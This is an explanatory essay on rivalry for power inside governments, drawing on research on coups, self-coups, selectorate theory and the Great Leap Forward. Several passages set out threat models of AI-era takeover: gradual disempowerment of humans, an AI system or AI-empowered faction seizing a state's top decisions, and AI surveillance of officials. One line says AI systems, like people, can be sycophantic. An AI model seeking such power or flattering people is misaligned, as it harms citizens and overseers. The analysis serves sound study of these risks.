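# Competition for Power Inside Governments, and Whether Controlling It Is Necessary to Prevent an AI-Era Takeover

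## What internal competition is and how it decides who rules

Internal competition is rivalry for power, office or resources among the people, factions and bodies inside one government. A minister who wants to be prime minister takes part in it, and so does a general who wants a larger share of the defence budget. Most of it is routine, and it strongly influences who rules under any system. A government that defeats every outside rival can still lose its highest offices to someone who already works there.

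Nobody rules alone, so people who compete inside a government compete largely for other people's support. One way to win it is coalition building, which means gathering supporters who will keep backing the same person or plan. Two junior ministers start a coalition when they agree to support the same candidate for party leader, each hoping for a better post if she wins. Another way is sycophancy, which means telling someone what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Both people and AI systems can do it. For example, a deputy might tell the transport minister that a late railway is on schedule because he saw the last deputy punished for telling her otherwise. A third way is vote-buying, which means giving money, office or favours in return for a vote. Inside a government, these votes mostly belong to legislators, council members and judges. A council leader who is one vote short on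 the budget might offer a wavering colleague a paid committee chair.

These methods affect the outcome in different ways. A coalition determines who has enough backing to take and keep office, and selectorate theory is political scientists' formal account of whose backing a leader needs. Sycophancy influences who gets promoted and distorts what the leader knows. A bought vote changes one formal decision without changing anyone's mind. In practice the methods overlap. The lunch between the junior ministers already comes close to vote-buying, and joining a coalition often requires flattery.

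### When rivalry becomes a takeover

A top-level takeover happens when a person, a faction or an AI system gains control of a state's highest decisions in a way that others can no longer lawfully reverse. The last condition is mainly what distinguishes a takeover from an ordinary contest. If a prime minister loses a party vote to a rival, the contest is ordinary because the same party can vote again next year. It becomes a takeover if the winner then closes the court that hears election disputes and postpones the next election indefinitely.

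Takeovers happen by deliberate seizure or by gradual displacement. The familiar kind of seizure is the coup. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2016), the guide to a standard dataset, defines a coup as a forceful seizure of executive office by insiders, namely a dissident faction within the country's ruling or political elites. The seizure must also substantially change the leadership and its policies.

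In a self-coup, someone who already holds high office seizes more power by removing the limits on it. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in *Asia Times* in December 2024, describe self-coups as "coups in reverse", in which the leader acts illegally against other parts of the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay longer or gain more power. They count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, against about half of ordinary coup attempts. Part of that gap probably exists because a president can wait for a favourable moment and presumably doesn't try without one. But an incumbent also has advantages that no outside plotter has, including a staff and legal authority over the army. According to Chin and Wright, self-coups have overtaken ordinary coups as the leading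 cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, facing a parliament controlled by the opposition, declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, but the attempt failed after six hours. Commanders mobilised elite military units to occupy key institutions, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that the National Assembly voted to demand repeal just after 1:00 am, and that Yoon announced on television at about 4:30 am that he would rescind the order. Aurel Croissant, a political scientist at Heidelberg University, told Michigan Public (2025) that it was "a textbook example" of a self-coup. In his view, the essential feature of a self-coup is stopping another branch of government from doing its constitutional work and holding the government to account.

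All 190 members present voted against Yoon, including 18 from his own party. The other 172 were already a majority of the 300 seats, so the 18 did not change the outcome, but their votes showed that the president could not rely on his own side. That matters because, as Chin and Wright report, most failed self-coups fail when military and party elites defect. The speed of the reversal is not very reassuring, since GIGA traces the crisis partly to Yoon's politicisation of the security sector and concludes that partisan security networks can undermine even well-institutionalised democracies.

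Illegality and irreversibility don't always go together. Chin and Wright leave Bolivia's Evo Morales out of their list because the procedure that let him run again in 2017 was constitutional and approved by the courts. That rule is sensible for a dataset of coups but too narrow for someone protecting a government, because a leader may remove the means of correction through a series of lawful steps, while a flagrantly illegal order may fail quickly.

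### Losing control while keeping the title

In gradual displacement, office-holders keep their titles but lose real control, without anyone having to plan it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used the British monarchy as an example in a January 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Kings once held absolute power, but they became figureheads as the important discussions and decisions moved, over a long period, to Parliament and other bodies.

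Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the main account of how AI could do something similar to people in general. The paper describes a process in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any sudden seizure or coordinated attempt to gain power. Gradual displacement, in the sense that matters for a government's top offices, is narrower because it concerns the people who are formally in charge.

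Kulveit and colleagues argue that two things keep a state responsive to its people. One is explicit control, such as voting. The other is the state's dependence on human workers, taxpayers and officials, which gives it a reason to treat them tolerably. They expect that if AI systems take over the work, this dependence will shrink and explicit control will weaken with it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a say.

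Internal competition is part of what pushes officials to hand decisions to AI. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI systems because those who rely on AI for everyday business will be more effective than those who don't, and he thinks voters may even feel better represented in the short run. Officials who insist on doing their own thinking then lose ground to colleagues who delegate it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predict that, at every level of decision-making, people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually give way to people who go along with it. Each act of delegation can be reasonable on its own, and no public announcement marks the point at which advice becomes control.

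The evidence is much stronger for coups and self-coups, which have been dated and counted over some eighty years, than for gradual displacement by AI. The case for gradual displacement rests on a causal argument and some historical analogies, not all of which suggest that displacement is harmful. Most people would say that Britain gained when its kings lost control, but that transfer was tolerable because power went to bodies that others could still check and replace. The two routes may also combine. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely future is some gradual loss of control followed by a fast one, such as a coup, once the military is largely automated and a takeover needs fewer people's cooperation.

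### How often insiders bring leaders down

The best-known count of how often insiders, rather than crowds, assassins or foreign armies, remove authoritarian leaders comes from the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). It covers all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by nonconstitutional means. Svolik could establish the cause unambiguously for 303 of them.

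| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders ("coup d'état") | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than two-thirds of these leaders, over three times as many as uprisings and public pressure combined. Coups remain the largest category even when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, who may have been too new to defend themselves.

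In his data, "coup" means forced removal by any insider, whether from the leader's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, so it covers much more than military takeovers. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts, although the Communist Party's own bodies formally approved it. The total excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election, lost a vote in a ruling body or handed over to an heir. The finding that insiders removed two-thirds of dictators therefore applies only to those who left office irregularly.

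In another respect, the table understates the role of insiders, because a popular uprising can force them to choose a side. Svolik's model case of a ruler brought down by the masses is Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian dictator who fell in December 1989 after a rally of roughly 100,000 people turned against him. But Ceauşescu had ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, and his position became hopeless when the army refused to go on using force.

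Coups have also become rarer. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends Svolik's data to 2012. Military coups accounted for almost half of autocrats' exits from office in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 percent in the decade to 2012. The share of autocrats who fell amid revolt tripled after the end of the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. These figures are shares of all exits, including constitutional ones and deaths, so they can't be compared directly with Svolik's 68 percent. Even so, the decline in coups is large enough that the 1946–2008 average can't be treated as today's rate.

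Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's explanations mostly concern coups rather than rivalry in general. Military regimes, where coups are almost the normal way to change leaders, made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent when they wrote. Western governments had also begun to suspend aid after coups against elected leaders. Neither change would stop officials from competing in other ways. Self-coups by elected leaders, which neither count was designed to capture, have been rising.

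Many of the 205 removals replaced one unaccountable ruler with another, so the country was no more captured afterwards than before. Svolik's figures show who was in a position to remove a leader, but not the probability that rivalry inside a constitutional government will end in a takeover.

### Rivals as a safeguard

The people who can bring down a leader can also restrain one. James Madison built a theory of government on this in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), which defended the proposed United States Constitution. He argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" because written boundaries would not be enough to stop one branch of government from absorbing the others.

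Madison argued that members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature can cut is independent only in name. Each office-holder also needs the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment, meaning a power such as a veto and a selfish reason to use it. The strength of the defence should match the danger of attack. Each person's private interest must be tied to the rights of the office, so that a senator who wants to be important will defend the Senate's powers. Madison wrote that no government would be necessary if men were angels, and these arrangements do not require office-holders to be virtuous.

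Svolik finds a rougher version of the same mechanism in dictatorships. A dictator needs allies to govern but is tempted to take power at their expense. No independent court can enforce the bargain between them, so the only effective deterrent is the allies' threat to remove him. A credible threat restrains him, though imperfectly. If he gets away with several encroachments in a row, he may grow too strong for them to stop, as did Stalin, who began as first among equals. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and their allies rarely remove them. A foreign occupier ended Saddam Hussein's rule, an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's, and Stalin died of a stroke.

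When a government's inner circle shows little open conflict, rivals may be settling their disputes lawfully, or one of them may have already won. A government that suppressed all internal competition to remove the danger it poses would also remove the deterrent it provides against a takeover.

Madison's mechanism works only while people's ambitions stay tied to their own institutions, and all three forms of competition strain that tie. A legislator whose career depends entirely on the president's coalition has little reason to defend the legislature. An adviser who rises by pleasing the leader will not warn of an encroachment, and a judge who has sold a vote has handed the court's power to the buyer. The offices may all still exist on paper even though no one in them has a motive to resist.

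It is unclear how reliably rivalry keeps reappearing. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "what is stable at the top?" is a large open empirical question. He contrasted a world government that consolidates power and lasts with the Roman Empire, where new religions and cultural rivalries grew up inside until it fell. For a single state, the question is whether someone can win the internal competition permanently, and what a government would have to control to prevent that.

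## Coalition building: whose support a ruler needs

To judge whether a leader could permanently win the internal competition for power, a defender first has to know whose support she depends on, because those people can stop her. An organisation chart is a poor guide to who they are. A minister near the top might resign without endangering the leader, while the owner of the country's largest bank, who isn't on the chart, could bring her down.

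Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, give a two-part test for whether a group's support matters to a regime. The group must back the existing regime, for whatever reason, and withdrawing its support must substantially raise the regime's risk of losing power. A group can meet the second condition only if it has resources such as weapons, money, politically relevant knowledge or the ability to mobilize large crowds. A presidential guard that likes the president meets both conditions. A loyal but powerless youth league fails the second, and a powerful general who already wants the regime gone fails the first.

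The test concerns regimes, meaning the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, and a regime's supporters may not be the leader's. In a military junta they are nearly the same people, because the only rule is what the junta prefers. In a democracy, a prime minister needs the support of her party's legislators to stay in office, while the rules depend on support from much wider groups. Among these, Knutsen and colleagues single out the urban middle class in modern, developed democracies. A defender needs to identify both groups of supporters, because the legislators can remove a leader who overreaches and the wider public may tolerate the overreach.

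One way to judge whose support a leader needs is to ask what the leader couldn't do if a group stopped cooperating for a month, and who could replace that group. If a prime minister's party holds 110 of the 200 seats in parliament and she needs 101 votes to survive, none of her legislators is essential, but any ten of them acting together are. The tax service has no vote on her future, but she needs its cooperation because a government that cannot collect taxes will soon struggle to pay its soldiers. Whether a group can be replaced matters just as much. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, quotes the former Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid recalling that his power kept growing once the regime admitted new political forces, because "the old guard understood that they were not indispensable".

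### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory reduces such a list to two numbers. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, of size S, as everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W is often around half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen powerful people. The theory also works outside governments. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk, applies it to company shareholders as well as to the Saudi royal family.

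A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as monopoly licences, which go only to the people she picks, or with public goods, such as reliable courts, which benefit everyone. The choice depends heavily on W, the number of supporters she needs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a leader who has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth $20. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, each would get only $10 and would rather have the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. On this account, corruption in a small coalition is a cheap way to pay supporters, and a leader who depends on it has little reason to root it out.

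A rival could try to outbid the current leader by offering to spend the whole budget on the people who bring him to power, but he can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Once in office, he will learn who his natural allies are and rebuild the coalition around them. The current leader has already done this, so her supporters know they are safe with her. In the model, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place in the rival's lasting coalition. With 10 places, that chance is one in two if the selectorate is 20 but one in a hundred if it is 1,000, which makes defecting much less attractive.

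A simplified version gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the leader hands out only private goods, that the annual budget is R, and that supporters value a dollar next year at a fraction δ of a dollar today. The smallest annual amount m that keeps her coalition loyal is then

m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

With a yearly budget of $1,000, a coalition of 10 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a leader can keep her supporters even if a rival offers each of them $100 in his first year. With a selectorate of 20, she has to spend $182 a year, or about $18 per supporter, and keeps the other $818. With a selectorate of 1,000, she has to spend $101, or about $10 per supporter.

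A leader therefore does best with a small winning coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this amounts to autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Almost anybody could in principle join the coalition, so its members know how easily the leader could replace them.

Her supporters' interests depend on the coalition's size. In a small coalition, each new member dilutes everyone's share, so the insiders agree with the leader that it should stay small. Past a certain size, private rewards are already thin and the insiders prefer a larger coalition, because it improves each member's chance of a place under the next leader and so forces the present one to work harder for them. A government that has always needed broad support thus contains many insiders with a reason to keep it that way. If someone shrinks the coalition far enough, the remaining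 insiders have a reason to keep it small.

The results also reverse when removing a leader takes a supermajority. She then needs only S − W + 1 loyal people to stop a rival from assembling W supporters. If a 100-member senate can remove a president only with 67 votes, the president needs to keep 34 senators loyal. A rule that protects a leader from frivolous removal also reduces the number of people she has to please.

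### How well the theory has done in tests

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested the theory at length. Coalition size (W) appeared to predict almost everything from economic growth to literacy, even when the regressions controlled for democracy. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) found that the control had not worked. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together (the correlation is 0.8), so a regression has to separate their effects. The 2003 book replaced each country's democracy score with the part that W and the size of the selectorate (S) could not predict. This credits W with everything it has in common with democracy, and Clarke and Stone proved that it gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether.

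Clarke and Stone then reran the regressions with the real scores. Larger coalitions, which were associated with higher government spending in the book, were now associated with lower spending. Of 70 coefficients, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. Some effects kept their sign but shrank a great deal. In the book, having the largest coalition rather than the smallest added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy, an estimate Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high.

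In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests with other elements of democracy as ordinary controls, and coalition size (W) had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. It also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31. These results restore reasonable support for the claim that leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods.

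It offers much less support for the claim about loyalty, which matters more to someone guarding against a takeover. Clarke and Stone mention in a footnote that the book's measures of W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, which makes them statistically identical. Data like these can't show whether supporters stay loyal because they fear exclusion or whether small coalitions differ from large ones in other ways. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita provide some indirect support in *Political Life Cycles*. They find that the longer leaders stay in office, the less they provide in total and the larger the share that goes to private goods. This is roughly what one would expect if supporters become surer of their places over time and so need less to stay loyal.

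Measurement is a more basic difficulty. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the two concepts are useful in autocracies where formal institutions for transferring power are missing or don't matter. They also consider the measures flawed, including those behind the theory's central claims about how long rulers survive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a replacement using indicators from V-Dem, a large research project that measures democracy. Knutsen and colleagues relied less on institutions and surveyed about 1,000 country experts on which social groups supported some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. They found that autocracies vary widely in the size of their support coalitions and that formal institutions explain only part of the variation, so an estimate of W based on a constitution would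 often be wrong.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, also use the expert data and report that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions last longer. An average regime supported by one social group has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 percent for one supported by ten or more. But a larger coalition lowers only the risk of a popular uprising and has no clear effect on the risk of a military coup or a self-coup, which should worry defenders. In their summary, they warn that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The experts were also judging mostly past regimes whose fate they knew, so some may have credited long-lived regimes with broader support than they had.

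None of this contradicts the prediction that leaders with small coalitions stay in power longer, because a leader's time in office is different from the regime's lifespan. A democracy can survive for a century while replacing its leader every few years, and a dictator's regime can collapse when he falls, even if he ruled through the terms of several democratic leaders.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes the theory's assumptions about insiders, arguing in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and earlier work that many of them don't owe their positions to the leader. Where an established party runs the country, a senior official who helps remove the leader can expect to keep his career. Most of the men who replaced Khrushchev in 1964 stayed in office or rose. Insiders have far more to fear from a change of leader where one man controls appointments and the security services.

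A supporter of the theory could answer that such a party really has a small selectorate. If only twenty people on its top committee have a say and eleven must agree, W/S is more than one-half, and the theory predicts weak loyalty. This answer has some force, but it lets the analyst choose S after seeing how the insiders behaved. It also assumes that places in the next coalition are assigned at random, whereas party rules and personal followings protect some people much better than others. For a particular government, it is probably safer to ask what each group would lose if the leader fell than to infer this from W/S.

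### Which coalitions hold together

A ruler may have many supporters who are unable to act together. Kaire, who studied 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017, separates the power that insiders hold (power-sharing) from their cohesion, by which he means how few distinct interests they represent. He scores their capacity to act against a ruler as power-sharing plus cohesion times power-sharing. If both are measured from 0 to 1, insiders with 0.8 for power score 1.52 when they are united, with a cohesion of 0.9, but 0.88 when they are divided, with a cohesion of 0.1. Equally united insiders with almost no power, at 0.1, score only 0.19.

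Kaire argues, partly against selectorate theory, that sharing power with many actors can leave a dictator safer, because those actors will struggle to agree on when to move against him and who should rule next. Weak factions expect stronger ones to betray them after a change of leader, so they side with the dictator. In Uzbekistan, ethnic conflict inside the ruling coalition left its members too distrustful of one another to stop the president from eroding their share of power. Adding people to a cabinet or a security council therefore doesn't make it a better check if its members can't trust one another.

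In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model when members of a ruling group can trust one another if nobody can make a binding promise. Each member has a known amount of power. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the others for good. Everyone wants to stay in the group and to have as large a share of its power as possible.

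In a hypothetical government, an interior minister has power 3, a party secretary has 4 and a general has 5. Expelling someone takes more than half the total of 12, so nobody can do it alone. The minister and the secretary have 7 between them and could expel the general. But the secretary would then hold 4 of the remaining 7 and could expel the minister, who foresees this and refuses. If the general and the minister expelled the secretary, the general would hold 5 of the remaining 8 and could expel the minister. If the general and the secretary expelled the minister, the general would hold 5 of the remaining 9 and could expel the secretary. Every possible pair includes someone who could be expelled next, and that person would refuse to join, so all three stay.

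If AI raises the general's power from 5 to 8, perhaps because he controls the best systems, he outweighs the other two combined, 8 to 7, and needs neither of them. Small changes in who gains or loses power can change this result.

| Change | Minister, secretary, general | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| The general gains 3 | 3, 4, 8 | The general rules alone |
| The minister gains 3 | 6, 4, 5 | All three stay |
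| Everyone's power doubles | 6, 8, 10 | All three stay |
| The minister loses all power | 0, 4, 5 | The general rules alone |
| An AI agency with power 10 joins | 3, 4, 5, plus 10 | The original three expel the agency |

In the fifth row, the general wins without gaining any power. The minister was the weakest of the three, but the secretary was safe only as long as the minister's power counted. Similarly, in Rome, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power until Crassus died in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. This example is hand-picked, and many things besides Crassus's death contributed to the war. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that two-person coalitions almost never hold under majority rule, so three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

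In the last row, the agency is the strongest member, but nobody will ally with it because it would dominate any one or two partners. The original three have a combined strength of 12 to its 10, so they can expel it, and they can trust one another once it has gone. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find conditions under which the most powerful individuals are left out of the ruling coalition. But the others can expel such a member only if they see how strong it is before it outweighs all of them combined.

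Power is harder to measure in reality than in the model, and people often discover who has more only by fighting. The model also leaves out promises that someone else will enforce, which constitutional governments provide. A judge with secure tenure, for example, doesn't need to be stronger than the minister who wants to remove her. The model describes a government whose courts and procedures no longer protect anyone, so it gives a rough idea of what would happen to current office-holders if those protections failed.

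### How AI could change whose support matters

History gives some support to the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that a state treats people tolerably because it depends on them. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and concludes that elites shared power largely because they needed willing soldiers for mass armies, taxpayers to fund wars and, later, educated workers. Many European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. This history doesn't prove that automation would reverse the process, since an institution can outlast the conditions that produced it, and people who already have the vote will fight to keep it.

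Inside a government, the equivalent is to replace officials whose consent the leader used to need. In the tax service, for example, if inspectors can halt revenue by refusing to work, they help keep the leader in office, even if nobody calls them supporters. If an AI system assesses and collects the taxes, the leader needs only the few people who run it. Replacing soldiers and officials matters for more immediate reasons during a coup, but it also reduces their bargaining power day to day.

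A leader's colleagues might not object to AI replacing some of them, because under the simplified formula those who remain are paid more. If the budget stays at $1,000 and the selectorate at 20, while AI cuts the coalition from 10 people to 2, the leader's total bill falls from $182 to $110. But each remaining supporter gets $55 instead of $18, about three times as much, at the expense of the eight who lost their places. Insiders who expect to keep their places may therefore help replace the others with AI.

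Automation can also create new people the leader can't do without. An engineer who can stop the tax system, or a company that can withdraw the model behind it, may pass Knutsen and colleagues' test. Whether they restrain the leader depends on whether she could replace them within days and whether they answer to anyone else. If Kaire is right about cohesion, a few united insiders with independent power might even be a better check than thousands of divided inspectors, though a small group is also easier to bribe or intimidate.

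AI could also help a leader watch her supporters. Kaire notes that insiders usually learn one another's real opinions through frequent informal contact away from the ruler. Software that reads officials' messages and tracks who meets whom could make that contact dangerous. Each insider might want the leader gone but have no safe way to find out that the others agree. They would keep their formal power but lose much of their ability to use it. Von Knebel similarly expects that AI could make coups less likely by giving autocrats a military advantage.

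Surveillance could work against a leader too. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because a rival doesn't yet know who his lasting allies will be. If he could use AI to identify them in advance and could commit to keeping them, they would value his promises more, and the leader would have to offer more to match them. But the leader probably has better data, and she can punish people for talking to him.

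Her own promises also become less believable. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which supporters help a leader only if they expect her to reward them later. They can't count on that unless she accepts limits on her authority and would lose their support if she broke those limits. A leader who could detect and crush any opposition among her supporters would have no reason to reward them once she was secure. Far-sighted supporters should therefore refuse to help build a system that gives her this power, even if she offers them a great deal, although each may hope she'll make an exception for them.

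In selectorate theory, a leader whose state grows richer from AI must spend more on her coalition, because a rival could use the same wealth to outbid her. In the simplified formula, doubling the budget doubles both what she must pay and what she keeps. She gains an advantage if the money would stay with her rather than pass to the rival with the office, for instance if AI profits flow into a fund that only her family controls. She can also save the surplus for a crisis, or spend it on new supporters so that she no longer needs the old ones.

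The best available evidence comes from other kinds of income. Egorov and Sonin cite Caselli and Tesei, who found that windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies significantly more autocratic. They also cite Brückner and Ciccone, who used changes in rainfall to show that temporary economic setbacks can create an opportunity for democratic improvement. Rewards can also be goods. Archival records strongly suggest that the Soviet state allocated cars, which were prized possessions, mainly to buy the loyalty of mid-level officials. AI wealth may have different effects, particularly if it belongs to private companies that can move abroad.

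The speed of change may matter as much as its size. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues holds each member's power fixed, but suppose the minister and the secretary can see that the general's power will soon rise from 5 to 8. If the minister waits, the general will expel him. If he helps the secretary expel the general now, the secretary will expel him next. Because he loses either way, his refusal to join the secretary no longer holds the group together, and the secretary has a strong reason to expel the general before his power grows. A limit on the general's AI systems would protect both the minister and the secretary if someone outside the group could enforce it. They would have to agree on it while they still held 7 of the 12 units of power between them.

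## Sycophancy: why officials tell leaders what they want to hear

The minister and the secretary can agree to limit the general's AI systems only if they know how quickly his power is growing. Most of what they know comes from subordinates who hope for promotion. If the minister has told the cabinet that the general's new system is years from working, agreeing with him makes an analyst's judgment look good, while reporting that the system already works means telling him that he misinformed the cabinet.

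Most officials in this position don't need to lie, because they can leave out a figure, call a failure a delay, or wait for someone else to raise the problem. Competition adds to the pressure, because several people usually want the same post and the candid one stands out. Competition also changes who gets promoted. Suppose half of all junior officials are candid and the rest are flatterers, who are twice as likely to win promotion at each step. After three promotions, only one in nine of the remaining officials is candid, even if nobody has changed their behaviour.

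### How a reasonable manager creates yes-men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that flattery can result from a sensible attempt to make people work. Suppose a minister asks an engineer how late a railway will be. She can't see how carefully he studies the question, so she can't reward his effort directly. But she has a rough estimate of her own, and because both are estimating the same delay, careful work should usually bring his answer closer to hers than a lazy guess would. She therefore rewards him when his report agrees with her estimate.

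This works until the engineer learns something about what she thinks. His reward depends on matching her opinion, so his best report is his guess of that opinion, and his own findings become only a clue to it. In a simplified version, he reports

r = (1 − w)f + wh

where f is his honest finding, h is what he has heard about her view, and w is the weight he gives to what he has heard. If he finds that the railway is 12 months late, has heard that she expects 2 months, and sets w at 0.6, he reports 6 months. If she knew what he had heard and how much he relied on it, she could work backwards to 12. Usually she doesn't, and she can't tell his 6 from an honest 6. The better he knows her mind, the larger w becomes, so a close aide may tell her less than a stranger would.

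Prendergast concludes that an organisation may have to choose between effort and honesty, and that it may do best to give up incentive pay altogether. He also expects the urge to conform to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute the trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can make a worker both try hard and report truthfully. Their result is probably more useful to a firm than to a cabinet, because ministers don't work under finely tuned contracts, and the prize they want most is a promotion that the leader can grant or refuse for any reason.

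Even an elected president who wants candour can hardly avoid sycophancy. Some of the people around her want her to fail because another faction would gain, so she has to watch for sabotage and discourage disloyalty, and an honest objection can look like a hostile one. She also reached office through a run of victories, probably with a good deal of luck and often by pressing on when others doubted her, which taught her to trust her own judgement. She may still accept correction when the facts are clear, such as when an unemployment figure is wrong. But many questions reach a president because the facts are unclear, and then she has little to go on except her opinion of the adviser.

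### What happens to bad news on the way up

A report usually passes through several people before it reaches a leader. If each of four officials in a chain passes on bad news 70 percent of the time, the leader hears about 24 percent of it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24), even though each official is usually honest.

Now suppose she also has an inspector who visits the site and reports directly to her, again with probability 0.7. She stays ignorant only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.76 × 0.3, or about 0.23. The share of bad news that reaches her rises to 77 percent, a much larger improvement than other reforms achieve.

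| Arrangement | Bad news that reaches the leader |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each passing on 0.7 | 24% |
| Three layers, each passing on 0.7 | 34% |
| Four layers, each passing on 0.8 | 41% |
| Four layers at 0.7, plus an inspector who relies on the second layer's files | 42% |
| Four layers at 0.7, plus an inspector who sees for himself | 77% |

If she only improved her officials, she would have to raise each layer's probability to about 0.94 to match the independent inspector. The fourth row shows how much of the inspector's value comes from his independence. If he works from files that two layers of officials have already cleaned, he can't report what they removed.

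The inspector also makes silence stronger evidence that a project has not failed. If half of all projects fail and the leader has only her four layers, hearing nothing lowers the chance that a given project has failed from 50 percent to 43 percent. With the independent inspector, hearing nothing lowers it to 19 percent.

This arithmetic assumes each official's choice is independent of the others'. In a real ministry, officials at every level may pass on trivial bad news but withhold anything that embarrasses the leader. An average of 24 percent would then overstate how much she hears about her own mistakes.

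### The Great Leap Forward

The best-studied case is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrialisation and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in China in 1958. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites estimates that the resulting famine killed between 16 and 30 million people. Mao had made his preferences plain before the famine. He pressed Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, two senior leaders who had urged caution, into confessing mistakes. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo, the party's top committee.

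Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested whether ambition explains why some provinces took far more grain from their peasants than others. They used the party's ranks, in which full members of the Central Committee stood below the Politburo and above alternate members. The Politburo had only about 20 seats, mostly held by veterans of the revolutionary wars (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*), so a provincial leader who was already a full member had little hope of rising further. An alternate member could still hope for full membership, which brought much greater privileges and power.

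Alternate members took more from their provinces than full members did, as we would expect if ambition mattered. Their excess procurement ratio was about 3 percent higher, a gap that Kung and Chen associate with about 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. Rank alone accounts for nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate, which is a large share for one characteristic of an official, though other causes account for most of the variation.

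Alternate and full members might have differed in other ways, such as age or conviction. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, therefore compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, where such differences should be small. Among these officials, the procurement gap between alternate and full members was three times the average gap. Kung suggests this may explain why Mao promoted a few radical full members shortly before the Leap. The promotions showed other full members that they still had something to compete for.

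*A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?* (2014) puts more weight on political loyalty, and links the famine's severity to provincial leaders who owed their posts to special promotions in the later 1950s. Loyalty and ambition are hard to separate as explanations, since a leader who promotes enthusiasts gets officials who are both grateful and ambitious. Under either explanation, the ruler's control of careers shaped how officials treated the people they governed.

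Officials could please their superiors by taking too much grain, and also by exaggerating how much had been grown. Fan and colleagues studied these exaggerated reports. Local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. The record claim for wheat rose from about 15 tonnes per hectare in early June 1958 to 64 in late September. For rice, it reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, when ten would be a very good harvest today. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their grain output that year, by amounts ranging from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

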